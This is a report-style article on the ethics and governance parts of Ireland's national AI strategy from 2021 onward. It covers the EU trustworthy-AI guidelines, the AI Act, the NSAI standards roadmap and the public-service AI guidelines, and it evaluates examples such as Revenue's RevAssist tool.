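# Ethics, Governance and Public Trust in Ireland's National AI Strategy

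## 2018 to 2021: European ethics guidelines and the first Irish strategy

"AI – Here for Good" is Ireland's first national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). It sets out how the government wanted businesses, public bodies and the public to use AI, and what safeguards it planned. The Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, and Robert Troy, a junior minister, launched it on 8 July 2021. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment ("the Department") leads the strategy, though many other public bodies have actions to carry out under it. In its launch statement, *Taoiseach and Minister Troy launch Government Roadmap for AI in Ireland* (2021), the Department described the strategy as part of the Economic Recovery Plan, the government's programme for jobs and growth after the pandemic. It presented AI first as a driver of productivity, and governance as the way to make that use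 of AI acceptable to society.

The strategy runs to 73 pages. Pham (2021), in *"AI: Here for Good" – Ireland releases national AI strategy*, quoted Troy's foreword, which names three core principles: a human-centric approach to applying AI, openness to innovation, and good governance that builds enough trust and confidence for innovation to flourish. Troy wanted trust to be "the ultimate marker of success".

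The strategy groups its eight themed chapters, called strands, under three headings. The first, "Building public trust in AI", covers strand 1, on AI and society, and strand 2, on "a governance ecosystem that promotes trustworthy AI". The second, on economic and societal benefit, covers AI adoption by Irish enterprise (strand 3) and by the public service (strand 4). The third covers the remaining four strands, the "enablers": research and innovation, education and skills, infrastructure, and implementation of the strategy.

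Strands 1 and 2 of the strategy contain its promises on trust and governance. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *AI – Here for Good: Progress Report on the National AI Strategy* (2023) describes strand 1 as demystifying AI and raising awareness of its potential, and strand 2 as providing the legal, ethical and technical rules that public trust depends on. Neither strand called for a separate Irish code. On ethics, Troy pointed at the launch to two existing European documents, a set of ethics guidelines and an assessment list, according to the Irish Examiner's *Artificial intelligence does not represent a threat to jobs, Taoiseach says* (2021).

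### Trustworthy AI and the seven requirements

Both documents came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), which the European Commission set up in June 2018 with 52 members from universities, industry, civil society and the public sector. Barry O'Sullivan, a computer scientist at University College Cork, became its vice-chair that July, according to the European Commission's profile *Barry O'Sullivan*. The group published a first draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019.

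As the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises them, the guidelines define trustworthy AI by three parts. It is lawful, meaning that it respects the laws that apply to it. It is ethical, meaning that it respects ethical principles and values. And it is robust, both technically and in the social setting where people use it. From this the group derived seven requirements, which the Irish public service later adopted for its own use of AI. A program that ranks job applications for an employer can illustrate all of them:

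1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and supervise the system, so a recruiter is able to overrule the ranking.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reproducible and has a fallback plan, so the same CV gets the same score twice, and staff can take over if the program fails.
3. Privacy and data governance: the operator protects personal data and controls its quality and who has access to it, so an applicant's medical history does not find its way into the score.
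4. Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system and can get an explanation suited to them, so a rejected applicant learns that a program did the ranking and what counted against her.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the developer avoids unfair bias and makes the system accessible, so a program trained on the records of a mostly male workforce does not mark women down.
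6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers consider the wider effects, including those on future generations, so the employer takes account of the electricity the program consumes.
7. Accountability: somebody answers for the outcome, auditors can examine the system and people can seek redress, so the applicant has a named person to appeal to.

The guidelines included a trial list of questions for checking a system against each requirement. More than 350 stakeholders helped test it, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), and the group presented the final version in July 2020. Developers and users of AI fill in the list themselves, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* lets them choose the elements that suit their system and add others. After the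 trial, the group shortened the list and separated legal obligations from recommendations. University College Cork hosts the web version for the Commission, as Pham noted, so one of the two European documents Troy cited was already available on an Irish university's site.

### Voluntary guidelines and the proposed law

Criticism of the guidelines began inside the group that wrote them. The digital rights organisation Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi was a member, supported the aims but stressed in *Laying down the law on AI* that a voluntary framework could only be a first step. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and fellow member, was harsher in a commentary carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He called the text a compromise that he was not proud of, although he also thought it the best in the world on its subject. He also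 objected to the name, because he thought only humans, not machines, can be trustworthy. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* explains that by "ethics washing" he meant companies joining an ethical debate to postpone or prevent regulation, since the longer the debate lasts, the longer they go without new laws. If Metzinger was right, the Irish government had based the ethical part of its strategy on a text that no company had to follow.

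Binding law was already under negotiation when Ireland launched its strategy. The European Commission had proposed the regulation that became the EU AI Act eleven weeks earlier, on 21 April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk and bans those that pose an unacceptable risk. The European Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), gives the examples of "social scoring" by governments and talking toys that encourage children to do dangerous things. High-risk systems, such as software that scores exams or assists in surgery, are allowed only if they meet strict requirements on data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, have only minimum transparency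 duties, according to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters and video games, face no new rules, and the Parliament's summary places the vast majority of AI systems in this category.

The Commission published its White Paper on AI legislation ten months after the guidelines and the draft law fourteen months after that. This timing suggests that the ethics debate was not staged to prevent legislation, and it answers much of that objection. Most of the seven requirements reappear among the draft law's duties for high-risk systems, and the Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2021) told its clients to expect fines of up to €30 million or 6% of annual turnover, whichever was higher.

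However, the Act entered into force more than three years after the Irish launch, and until then only existing law, such as data protection and equality law, was binding. The planned binding rules were also limited in scope. The Commission proposed voluntary codes of conduct for everything below high risk, and societal and environmental well-being has no counterpart in the Parliament's list of high-risk duties. Recital 27 of the final Act still refers to the HLEG's list as "seven non-binding ethical principles".

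### The thirteen actions of strands 1 and 2

The Irish government built the same division into its strategy. The Law Society of Ireland's *Rationale for high-stakes AI decisions 'must be public and transparent'* (2021) describes a "smart mix" of laws, regulatory institutions and voluntary systems. Ireland would prohibit social scoring. High-risk uses such as recruitment would need a conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets legal requirements before it is used. For other systems, the government would consider pilot programmes, standards, labels and certificates. It considered existing Irish law largely sufficient, with some gaps that might need more regulation. It also pledged that information about how AI systems make consequential decisions must be public and understandable.

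The table lists what public bodies undertook to do, as the Department recorded it in 2023. It gives departments by their main subject.

| No. | Action | Bodies responsible | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.i | Appoint an AI Ambassador to champion AI as a positive force | Enterprise | Create |
| 1.ii | Open a conversation about AI with children and young people through Comhairle na nÓg, the national structure for consulting them | Enterprise; Children | Create |
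| 1.iii | Promote and expand courses that teach the public about AI | Further and Higher Education | Create |
| 1.iv | Expand the AI for Societal Good challenge funds | Further and Higher Education, with Science Foundation Ireland; Public Expenditure; other relevant departments | Create |
| 1.v | Include opportunities for AI in future climate policies | Environment; Further and Higher Education, with Science Foundation Ireland; Enterprise; "DoT" | Consider |
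| 2.i | Continue to take an active part in EU talks on a regulatory framework for AI | Enterprise | Diplomacy |
| 2.ii | Consider a mechanism for a coordinated approach by Irish regulators to digital matters, including AI | "DOT"; Enterprise; Environment; Justice; Tourism and Culture; Children | Consider |
| 2.iii | Examine and promote ways to help businesses assess the trustworthiness of their own AI systems, including case studies and toolkits for small firms | Enterprise, with Enterprise Ireland and IDA Ireland; Further and Higher Education | Consider |
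| 2.iv | Publish a Standards and Assurance Roadmap for AI | Enterprise, with the National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI) | Create |
| 2.v | Investigate the potential and requirements of regulatory sandboxes for AI | Enterprise, with the NSAI, Enterprise Ireland and IDA Ireland; Further and Higher Education, with Science Foundation Ireland | Consider |
| 2.vi | Join the Global Partnership on AI | Enterprise; Foreign Affairs | Diplomacy |
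| 2.vii | Continue to advocate in multilateral forums for an ethical and human rights-based approach to AI | Foreign Affairs; other departments as appropriate | Diplomacy |
| 2.viii | Consider AI in a planned review of equality legislation | Children | Consider |

Enterprise Ireland supports Irish-owned firms, IDA Ireland seeks to attract foreign investors, and Science Foundation Ireland was the state's research funder. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme in which firms develop and test new systems with a regulator's guidance. The Global Partnership is an international initiative on responsible AI. The Department did not spell out "DoT" or "DOT", which could mean the Department of Transport or the Department of the Taoiseach.

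A few of the labels in the last column are debatable. Actions 1.iii and 1.iv expand existing things, 2.iii could produce actual toolkits, and 2.vi meant a new membership, whereas the other two diplomatic actions continued existing work. But the two strands still differ sharply. Four of the five actions in strand 1 create or expand something (an ambassador, a consultation, courses and funds). In strand 2, only the roadmap does. Of its other seven actions, four commit a public body to examine or consider a matter, and three are diplomatic. An action to "consider" is a weak promise because it is easy to complete without changing anything. By 2023 the Department had marked five of the thirteen actions complete.

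None of the thirteen set up a regulator, placed a duty on a company or gave anyone a right to complain, and none by itself fulfilled the pledge to make consequential decisions understandable. Ireland was relying on the AI Act for all of this. That choice was defensible, since the Commission had proposed a regulation partly to stop differing national rules from fragmenting the EU market. But it meant that the strongest part of Irish AI governance depended on negotiations in which Ireland was one of 27 member states.

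*The National AI Strategy in a European Context* (Lewis, 2021), an early and fairly favourable note for the Irish parliament's library service, rated the strategy against the 17 policy areas of the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI and gave it four out of five for its framework for trust. A four meant that the strategy included actions within existing national initiatives, and a five meant that it included new, funded ones, so the score measures how far planning had got, not whether the plan would work. Lewis based the rating on the ambassador, the roadmap and the drive for responsible use of AI in the public sector. He also asked how the government would coordinate two separate boards, one promoting AI in business and the other in public services.

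### Does governance produce trust, and trust adoption?

Strands 1 and 2 both rest on the claim that good governance leads people to trust AI, and that people who trust it will use it. The *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), published by EU Monitor, makes much the same argument for the Commission's draft law, which was meant to give people "the confidence to embrace AI-based solutions".

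Wim Naudé, an economist at University College Cork, disputed the Irish version in The Conversation in July 2021. He argued that the government assumed people distrust AI because they do not understand it. He thought one might instead expect people who understand AI better to trust it less, and that this would be a good thing. He also rejected the claim that distrust was holding firms back, arguing that they avoided AI because it was expensive and the returns were usually poor. In a US Census Bureau survey of more than 800,000 firms, only 2.9% were using machine learning in 2018. He also noted that the strategy mentions Google once and never mentions Amazon or Facebook, which is a serious omission in a plan for governing AI if, as he believed, a few platform companies dominate it.

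Research on whether governance builds trust is mixed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public attitudes, cites a Portuguese survey in which transparency and strong regulation were the most important elements in building trust in AI in public administration. It also cites an online experiment in Belgium, where general information about ethical AI barely changed people's trust or their support for policy. Their existing privacy concerns and trust in government predicted their answers better. The two results are compatible, because telling people that AI is ethical is different from regulating it. Together they favour strand 2 over strand 1 and, within strand 2, enforceable rules over guidelines.

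Irish survey results suggest that explaining AI to people is not enough to make them trust it. The Central Statistics Office reported that 56% of respondents in Ireland to a 2025 OECD survey said they understood the term AI well enough to explain it to someone else. Yet RED C Research's *WIN World Survey AI Index Irish Results* (2025) placed Ireland second from bottom worldwide on its AI index, with the largest gaps in trust and comfort. Because these are separate surveys, they cannot confirm Naudé's expectation that understanding lowers trust.

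The link between trust and adoption looks even weaker, at least for companies. The share of Irish enterprises using AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, according to the Central Statistics Office, even though public trust in 2025 was among the lowest anywhere. Naudé's view of AI as a poor investment is now dated, but his point that firms decide on business grounds has held up better. Small firms told the Small Firms Association that the main barriers to deeper use were lack of expertise, lack of time and lack of a clear strategy, according to RTÉ's *9 out of 10 small businesses use AI tools*.

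The case is less clear for individuals. RED C also found that people in Ireland use AI less than the global average, which fits the government's premise. But the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that over half of more than 48,000 people surveyed in 47 countries were unwilling to trust AI, and *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of the same respondents used it regularly. Some of them must therefore use a technology they do not trust. Many other people are affected by AI without ever deciding whether to use it. A job applicant, for example, has no say in whether an employer ranks CVs by machine, so her distrust does not slow adoption, and she depends for protection on a rule that the employer has to obey.

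## 2022 and 2023: public engagement and the standards roadmap

The government began with public awareness. In May 2022 Robert Troy, the junior minister who had helped launch the strategy, appointed Patricia Scanlon as Ireland's first AI Ambassador after an open call. Scanlon founded SoapBox Labs, a small Irish company, and had used AI to help children learn. According to the Department's *Minister Troy appoints Ireland’s first Artificial Intelligence Ambassador*, she was to lead a national conversation about AI, emphasising Ireland's ethical approach "and in particular its adoption by enterprise". Troy said that many people and businesses ignored or feared AI, and he wanted her to demystify it for them. The job therefore combined informing the public with promoting AI, and these aims can conflict because an honest account of the risks may put some people off.

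The Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ambassador Report on first year of activity* lists 20 events and 13 media items between May 2022 and May 2023. Four of the events were meetings of the Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum, which advises the government on getting firms to adopt digital technology. Two were meetings of a working group on trustworthy AI, two were part of the National Youth Assembly described below, and two were Scanlon's trips to San Francisco and Paris. The other ten were conferences and forums, mostly for people in government, business or technology, so the general public would have come across her mainly on the radio or in the press. The Department did not report how many people her appearances reached or whether anyone came to trust AI more. Scanlon's second and final year ended in May 2024, by which time she was also chairing the government's new AI Advisory Council.

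### The National Youth Assembly on AI

The strategy had promised a conversation with children and young people through Comhairle na nÓg. The enterprise and children's departments instead convened a one-day National Youth Assembly on AI at Trinity College Dublin on 12 October 2022. The Government of Ireland's *National Youth Assembly on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2022* reports 41 attendees aged 12 to 24, both sitting members of the National Youth Assembly of Ireland and guests from youth organisations. ADAPT (2022), a research centre that ran workshops there, counted 43 people aged 13 to 23. The organisers sent the delegates information packs and offered them an online session with experts, including Scanlon, Barry O'Sullivan of the HLEG and the Government Chief Information Officer.

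The delegates voted on 12 recommendations to Dara Calleary, Troy's successor. On trust and governance, they asked for:

- unbiased legislation that makes AI accessible to all and upholds human rights
- an ombudsman or regulator for AI, similar to the Data Protection Commission
- public funding for young people to teach others, such as older people, how to use AI
- a human rights approach to policy-making
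- AI as a well-funded subject at every level of education
- a universal basic income.

The other six concerned public services and skills, and included using AI to plan public transport and offering free courses to people who want to work with AI.

The call for an ombudsman or regulator went further than any of the actions in strands 1 and 2. The Department's *National Youth Assembly on Artificial Intelligence Report* also records the delegates' view that people would use AI more if they were confident in how the state regulated it. The government makes the same argument for strand 2. Some delegates, however, worried about "over-zealous legislation" that would limit the freedom to create AI.

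The Department committed only to considering the recommendations as policy developed, and it could mark the action complete without adopting any of them. The delegates were few, many were already active in youth organisations, and experts had briefed them, so their votes cannot replace a survey. The votes are better evidence of what engaged young people ask for after discussing the subject.

### The #DiscussAI programme

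ADAPT runs #DiscussAI, a much larger programme of public events that it launched in September 2021. By August 2023, the Department reported, the programme had "empowered more than 40,000 members of the public" to learn about AI and have their say on it. That is less than 1% of Ireland's population, but a large number for a research centre to reach in two years. ADAPT now puts the figure at more than 95,000, along with 180 researchers.

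The programme includes very different activities. ADAPT has held 22 "think-ins", where participants hear a short introduction to AI, discuss scenarios in small groups and report back with recommendations. It also trains teachers, runs sessions for older adults and stages exhibitions, including one where visitors try to tell human art from AI-generated art. More than 7,000 students a year typically take part in its school workshops. At that rate, five years of workshops would account for about 35,000 people, many of whom were there because their teacher had chosen the course.

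The totals therefore measure reach and give little indication of how deeply people engaged. ADAPT's evaluation is more informative. Participants consistently reported that they understood AI better, felt more confident discussing it in public and felt that researchers had acknowledged their views. These are self-reports from people who may already have been more interested in AI than most, and ADAPT does not list greater trust in AI among the benefits. Someone who left a think-in better informed and more sceptical would reasonably count as a success for the programme, but would not advance strand 1's aim of building "strong public trust in AI as a force for societal good".

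### The standards roadmap

The National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI), the state body for standards and certification, published Strand 2's main document, the *AI Standards & Assurance Roadmap*, in July 2023. A standard is an agreed technical document on how to make a product or run a process. Assurance covers the audits, certificates and other checks that give outsiders evidence that a system is trustworthy.

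NSAI drew on an expert group, the Top Team on Standards in AI, which it had set up in 2020 at the Department's request. According to NSAI's *Paper outlining the deliberations of the Top Team on Standards in AI* (2023), the team held two plenary meetings and divided into four working groups, for small firms and start-ups, multinationals, research, and legal and societal questions. The roadmap names 53 participants, including employees of IBM, Huawei, Microsoft, Oracle and Stripe, many academics, and staff of the consumer protection and medicines regulators. NSAI described the team as including civil society, but no trade union or human rights organisation appears among the affiliations, and people whom AI systems might rank or reject had little direct representation.

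The roadmap assigns NSAI to lead or co-lead the first nine of its ten actions and leaves the tenth to a future national AI authority.

| No. | Action | Measure of success | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish a guide matching EU and international standards to parts of the AI Act | Publication | Early 2024, if key European standards were ready |
| 2 | Run an awareness campaign on standards and certification, and expand a catalogue of use cases | Sales of AI standards in Ireland; publication of the catalogue; share of high-risk systems on the EU register that an Irish notified body has assessed | Ongoing |
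| 3 | Prepare to seek designation as a notified body for AI and to introduce certification schemes | National scheme in place | Before the Act applies |
| 4 | Publish guidance on certification and the Act's processes | Publication | Before the Act applies |
| 5 | Increase Irish participation and influence in international AI standards | Extent of Irish engagement | Ongoing |
| 6 | Broaden Ireland's AI standards committee, especially to small firms, legal and ethical experts and the public | Diverse membership | Ongoing |
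| 7 | Designate regulators early and set procedures for notified bodies | Publication of national structures and processes | Before the Act applies |
| 8 | Investigate funding for independent experts, small organisations, civil society and researchers to attend standards meetings | Number of such representatives | Ongoing |
| 9 | Connect publicly funded research more closely to standards work | Value and share of research proposals involving AI standards | Ongoing |
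| 10 | Develop a tool to help providers work out the risk category of their systems | Publication | Before the Act applies |

NSAI expected the Act to apply from about 2025. Half of the roadmap's actions have no end date, and some of its measures are weak. Sales of standards, for example, don't show whether firms followed them. Still, the roadmap is more specific than strand 2 of the strategy, where half of the actions are promises to examine or consider something.

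It also built on Ireland's existing role in writing international AI standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write these standards through a joint committee. NSAI provided the secretariat for the committee's working group on trustworthiness, a role it still held in 2025, and one of its experts led the group as convenor. A member of Ireland's national committee was project editor of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. An editor has real influence over a draft, but experts from many countries have to agree on the content.

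### From legal requirement to conformity assessment

For the EU AI Act, the most important documents are harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the European Commission's request to support a law. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, work together on AI, and NSAI is a member of both. The CV-ranking program from the earlier example can show how such a standard would work, in four steps:

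1. **Legal requirement.** The Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. Article 10 requires the company that develops it, the "provider", to examine its training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take suitable measures against them. It does not prescribe particular tests.
2. **Harmonised standard.** The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects in May 2023, including the governance and quality of datasets. A standard on that subject might explain how to check whether the training data represents women fairly and what records to keep.
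3. **Presumption of conformity.** The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it reviews each published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, has the reference published in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. They can still act on evidence that it does not.
4. **Conformity assessment.** Before selling the program, the provider checks its quality management system, technical documentation and design process against the Act. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the program in an EU database.

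Two official Irish statements do not fit this procedure. One, in the 2024 refresh of the strategy, is that firms "will be required to comply" with the standards. Article 40 contains no such duty. Firms must comply with the Act, and the standards are a voluntary way of doing so. The provider of the CV-ranking program could design its own tests for bias and document why they satisfy Article 10. It would have to demonstrate compliance without the presumption of conformity, so many firms will probably find it cheaper to follow the standards.

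The other statement is in the roadmap's foreword, where Geraldine Larkin, NSAI's chief executive, wrote that high-risk systems would demonstrate conformity "through the conformity assessment work of notified bodies", which are independent organisations designated by a state to carry out such checks. Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024 gives them a much smaller role. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and in seven of them, including employment, education and law enforcement, providers assess their own systems without a notified body. In the eighth, biometrics, which includes facial recognition, providers may assess their own systems if they have fully applied harmonised standards, and must normally use a notified body if they have not. AI in products such as medical devices follows the rules for that product, which often require a notified body.

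Larkin's statement therefore holds for many medical devices and some biometric systems but not for recruitment software. The Commission's 2021 draft had already made this distinction, so the statement was too broad even when NSAI published it. Self-assessment is common in EU product law, and the Commission can extend outside checks to the other seven areas. But the difference matters for public trust, because a rejected applicant who reads that her employer's software has passed a conformity assessment might assume that somebody independent had assessed it, when the company that sold it had done so. It also weakens one of the roadmap's measures of success, the share of registered high-risk systems assessed by an Irish notified body, because most kinds of system on the register will not need a notified body.

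### The roadmap's results by late 2026

Much of the roadmap depended on European standards that were delayed. The original deadline was April 2025, according to a Council of the EU timeline. The Commission later moved it to August 2026, with delivery projected for the second half of that year. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on a standard if national members had approved the draft at the public enquiry stage. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the drafting committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A fault found during the enquiry could therefore remain in the published standard.

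The first standard written to support the Act appeared by the end of July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The standard sets out how providers should run a quality management system, but it gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. Others were further behind. CEN-CENELEC's entry for the cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, shows that the draft reached the enquiry stage only in May 2026 and is due for publication in January 2027. The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more transparent, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

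Meanwhile, the EU postponed the duties that the standards support. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems in the eight listed areas, including recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than previously scheduled. Those for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from August 2028.

These delays largely explain why NSAI's guide matching standards to the Act did not appear in early 2024. NSAI had promised it for then on condition that the key European standards were ready, and they were not. It is unclear whether a version has appeared since. NSAI has published an introduction to ISO/IEC 42001, but that covers only one international standard.

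Certification has gone further, as NSAI now offers to certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. It has also set out the steps involved, which partly fulfils the promise of guidance on certification. Its auditors first review an organisation's documents and readiness, then examine whether its AI management system works in practice. They normally return every year, and the organisation must renew its certificate every three years. NSAI's *Request For Quotation* form is still marked as a draft, which suggests that the service is new.

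NSAI overstates the certificate's value under the AI Act when it advertises it as "a ready-made framework to demonstrate compliance" with new AI laws. ISO/IEC 42001 was expected in the roadmap to become the basis for conformity assessment, but CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate quality management standard for the Act. On its shop page for the Irish edition, *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), NSAI warns buyers that only standards cited in the Official Journal give a presumption of conformity. The certificate also applies to the organisation rather than to any one product. A recruitment company could hold it and still sell a program that marks women down, although a well-run management system should make that less likely.

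NSAI had not become a notified body for AI by the middle of 2026. Its *2025 Annual Report and Accounts*, signed that June, lists it as a notified body only for medical devices, construction products and measuring instruments. In 2023 Larkin had called it "strategically important for Ireland" to have its own notified body for AI. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives NSAI more time to seek designation. NSAI's delay in becoming a notified body may also matter less than the roadmap implied, because most providers in the eight listed areas can assess their own systems, and AI in medical devices falls within a field where NSAI already works.

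### The 2023 progress report

In August 2023, a month after the roadmap came out, the Department published its progress report on the strategy. The Department marked three of strand 1's five actions complete: appointing the ambassador, holding the conversation with young people and expanding the AI for Societal Good challenge funds. The public courses and the use of AI in climate policy were still in progress. In strand 2, it marked only two of eight actions complete: the roadmap and membership of the Global Partnership on AI, which Ireland had joined in 2021.

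The gap between the strands is partly due to how the government worded the actions. An appointment or a one-day assembly has an obvious end, whereas strand 2 included taking part in EU talks and advocating a human rights-based approach abroad, which could go on indefinitely. Ireland had done some work on both, taking part in the AI Act negotiations and, in November 2021, supporting UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which 193 countries adopted.

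The Department reported less progress on other unfinished actions. It had designated CeADAR, an applied AI centre, as a national hub to help small firms check whether their AI was trustworthy, but it reported no finished toolkit or case study. Work on regulatory sandboxes consisted mainly of monitoring an EU pilot and exploring one for financial technology. The Department also marked the action on equality legislation "in progress", but its account of strand 2 describes no work on it.

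## 2024 and 2025: public service rules, the AI Advisory Council and the revised strategy

While most of strand 2 was still unfinished in 2023, officials were writing rules for the public service, the one large user of AI that the government could instruct directly. The Department had convened a working group to agree principles for adopting and using AI. A minister told the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, that the group had considered a draft in March 2023. Another answer to the Oireachtas lists the group's members as twelve departments and state bodies, from Social Protection to the Defence Forces, and three outside experts: Barry O'Sullivan of the HLEG, the AI Ambassador Patricia Scanlon and Susan Leavy of University College Dublin. The list includes no trade union and no organisation representing patients, welfare claimants or asylum seekers, whom the systems might affect most.

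The group was still drafting that October, according to a further answer in the Oireachtas (2023). On 9 January 2024 the Cabinet approved its interim guidelines. The Irish government's *Government commits to using trustworthy AI in the Public Service* (2024) sets out the accompanying instruction that all AI tools the public service uses should comply with the HLEG's seven requirements. The Journal's *AI can be used to create drafts of government reports* (2025) notes that the public service includes staff in education, healthcare and the justice system as well as civil servants. The requirements, which no company had to follow, thus became government policy for a large part of the Irish workforce. The instruction covers older systems as well as new purchases. However, the instruction is not legislation, and the interim guidelines set no penalty for a public body that does not comply.

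### From interim to full guidelines

The Irish government's *Interim Guidelines for Use of AI in the Public Service* (2024) make public bodies responsible for the AI systems they use, even those built by companies. An official who wants to adopt a tool must first judge how risky the use is. A use is likely to be high-risk if it could affect people's fundamental rights or well-being, as in decisions on benefits, asylum or policing. In those cases the official should get expert guidance, and a human must make the final decision. The guidelines give inventory systems and chatbots as examples of low-risk uses.

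Some duties apply at every level of risk. Staff must critically review the system's output. The public body must consider bias before it introduces any system, testing those it builds and evaluating those it buys. Senior managers sign off the ethics tests, and the user manual lists a contact for ethical problems.

The interim guidelines wrongly stated that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires permission for any use of personally identifiable information. Consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for using personal data, and public bodies often rely on another, the need to carry out a public task.

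Jack Chambers, the minister for public expenditure, launched the full guidelines on 8 May 2025. They run to 84 pages, according to Pinsent Masons' *Irish government publishes new AI guidelines for public sector workers*. *Minister Chambers launches guidelines on the use of AI* (Department of Public Expenditure, NDP Delivery and Reform, 2025) lists the resources that come with them: a set of principles, a framework for deciding whether to use AI, a planning tool called the Responsible AI Canvas, and guidance for each stage of a system's life.

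*Public service Guidelines on the use of AI focus on innovation* (Sheehan, 2025) describes the main duties. Officials start their business case from the option of doing nothing, partly because new technology tends to cost early adopters more. They consult their data protection officer, complete a data protection impact assessment, check the dataset for unfair bias and prepare a fallback in case the system fails. Someone in the organisation must remain accountable for every stage. The public body should evaluate the system against its previous way of working.

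The rules are stricter for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Sanchez-Graells, in *GenAI in the public sector*, quotes a recommendation that departments restrict access to these tools by default and allow it "only as an exception", with an approved business case and after a risk assessment. RTÉ's *What is in the Govt's AI guidelines for public service?* reports that the guidelines also advise against free tools such as ChatGPT, because the provider could train its model on what staff type in. Staff can use AI to draft documents, summarise reports and help with translation.

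This is more permissive than some earlier advice. In June 2023 the National Cyber Security Centre recommended that public bodies not use generative AI to answer parliamentary questions or help draft government policy, as a minister told the Oireachtas (2025). The Irish Examiner's *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (TDs are members of the Dáil, the lower house) reports that departments still follow the advice on parliamentary questions. The advice on drafting policy is harder to reconcile with the full guidelines, which include policy analysis among the tasks that AI can support.

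Every approval comes from inside the public body. Marianne Cassidy, the senior official responsible for public service transformation, called the guidelines an "empowering framework" for bodies to introduce their own AI, according to the Irish Examiner's *Artificial intelligence not the 'the be all and end all'*. She also said 30 to 40 pilot schemes had produced results ranging from positive to negative, and that output was poor where the data was not in order. A database at Colombia's University of the Andes lists the Department of Public Expenditure, Infrastructure, Public Service Reform and Digitalisation's *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of AI in the Public Service* (2025) as in force but not mandatory. Sanchez-Graells welcomed the default restriction on generative AI but expected it to be hard to enforce. Staff can turn to free tools on their own, and suppliers keep adding AI to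 software that public bodies already have.

Unions broadly welcomed the guidelines but thought they paid too little attention to jobs. Chambers replied that wider use of AI was not intended to reduce staff numbers. But Ross (2025) reports in *The tAIxman* that Ruth Kennedy, a commissioner at the tax authority, had said she expected its workforce to shrink over time.

### RevAssist at the tax authority

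The Revenue Commissioners ("Revenue"), Ireland's tax and customs authority, introduced an internal search tool called RevAssist in June 2024, when only the interim guidelines were in place. It is one of the best-documented AI systems in the Irish public service. Staff type in a question, and a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, writes a short answer based on about 1,500 tax and duty manuals, with links to its sources. Staff must verify the answer and can log mistakes, according to eolas Magazine's *Transforming the delivery of services with AI*. Vincent Duffy, Revenue's chief technology officer, said in eolas Magazine's *How Revenue uses AI to improve the user experience* that Revenue's AI governance drew on the HLEG's guidelines and that it had no intention of letting AI make automatic decisions about taxpayers.

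Ross describes what appears to be the same tool, called "Revenue helper", as available to all 7,000 staff. He reports that limiting it to Revenue's own information avoids the risk of "hallucination", in which a model invents an answer. This limit reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a model can still summarise a correct manual wrongly. Revenue therefore needs a way to log errors.

In an invented example of how the safeguards might work, a caller asks whether she can claim tax relief for working from home, and RevAssist's answer leaves out one of the conditions. The official checks the linked manual, finds the missing condition, gives the caller the right answer and logs the error. If the official has a long queue of calls and reads out RevAssist's answer unchecked, the caller may claim money she is not entitled to, without knowing that AI was involved. Human oversight therefore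 depends on staff having time to check answers. Kennedy and Duffy describe the verification and the error log but give no figures for how often the tool is wrong or how often staff catch its errors.

### Chatbots at the Department of Justice

Chatbots at the Department of Justice raise the question of whether anyone checks compliance with the interim guidelines. In January 2025 the justice minister told the Dáil that the department complied with them, according to the Oireachtas' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But that October the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, told a parliamentary committee that it had learned through freedom of information requests of three chatbots for questions about immigration and international protection. The department had held no tender and carried out no risk assessment, bias tests or environmental impact assessment for any of them,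 according to The Irish Times' *AI use in public services carries 'high risks', committee hears* (2025). Enterprise Ireland said that the chatbots came from a "pre-commercial initiative" for new technologies, as the Dublin Inquirer's *Was the Department of Justice using experimental chatbots to give immigration advice?* reports.

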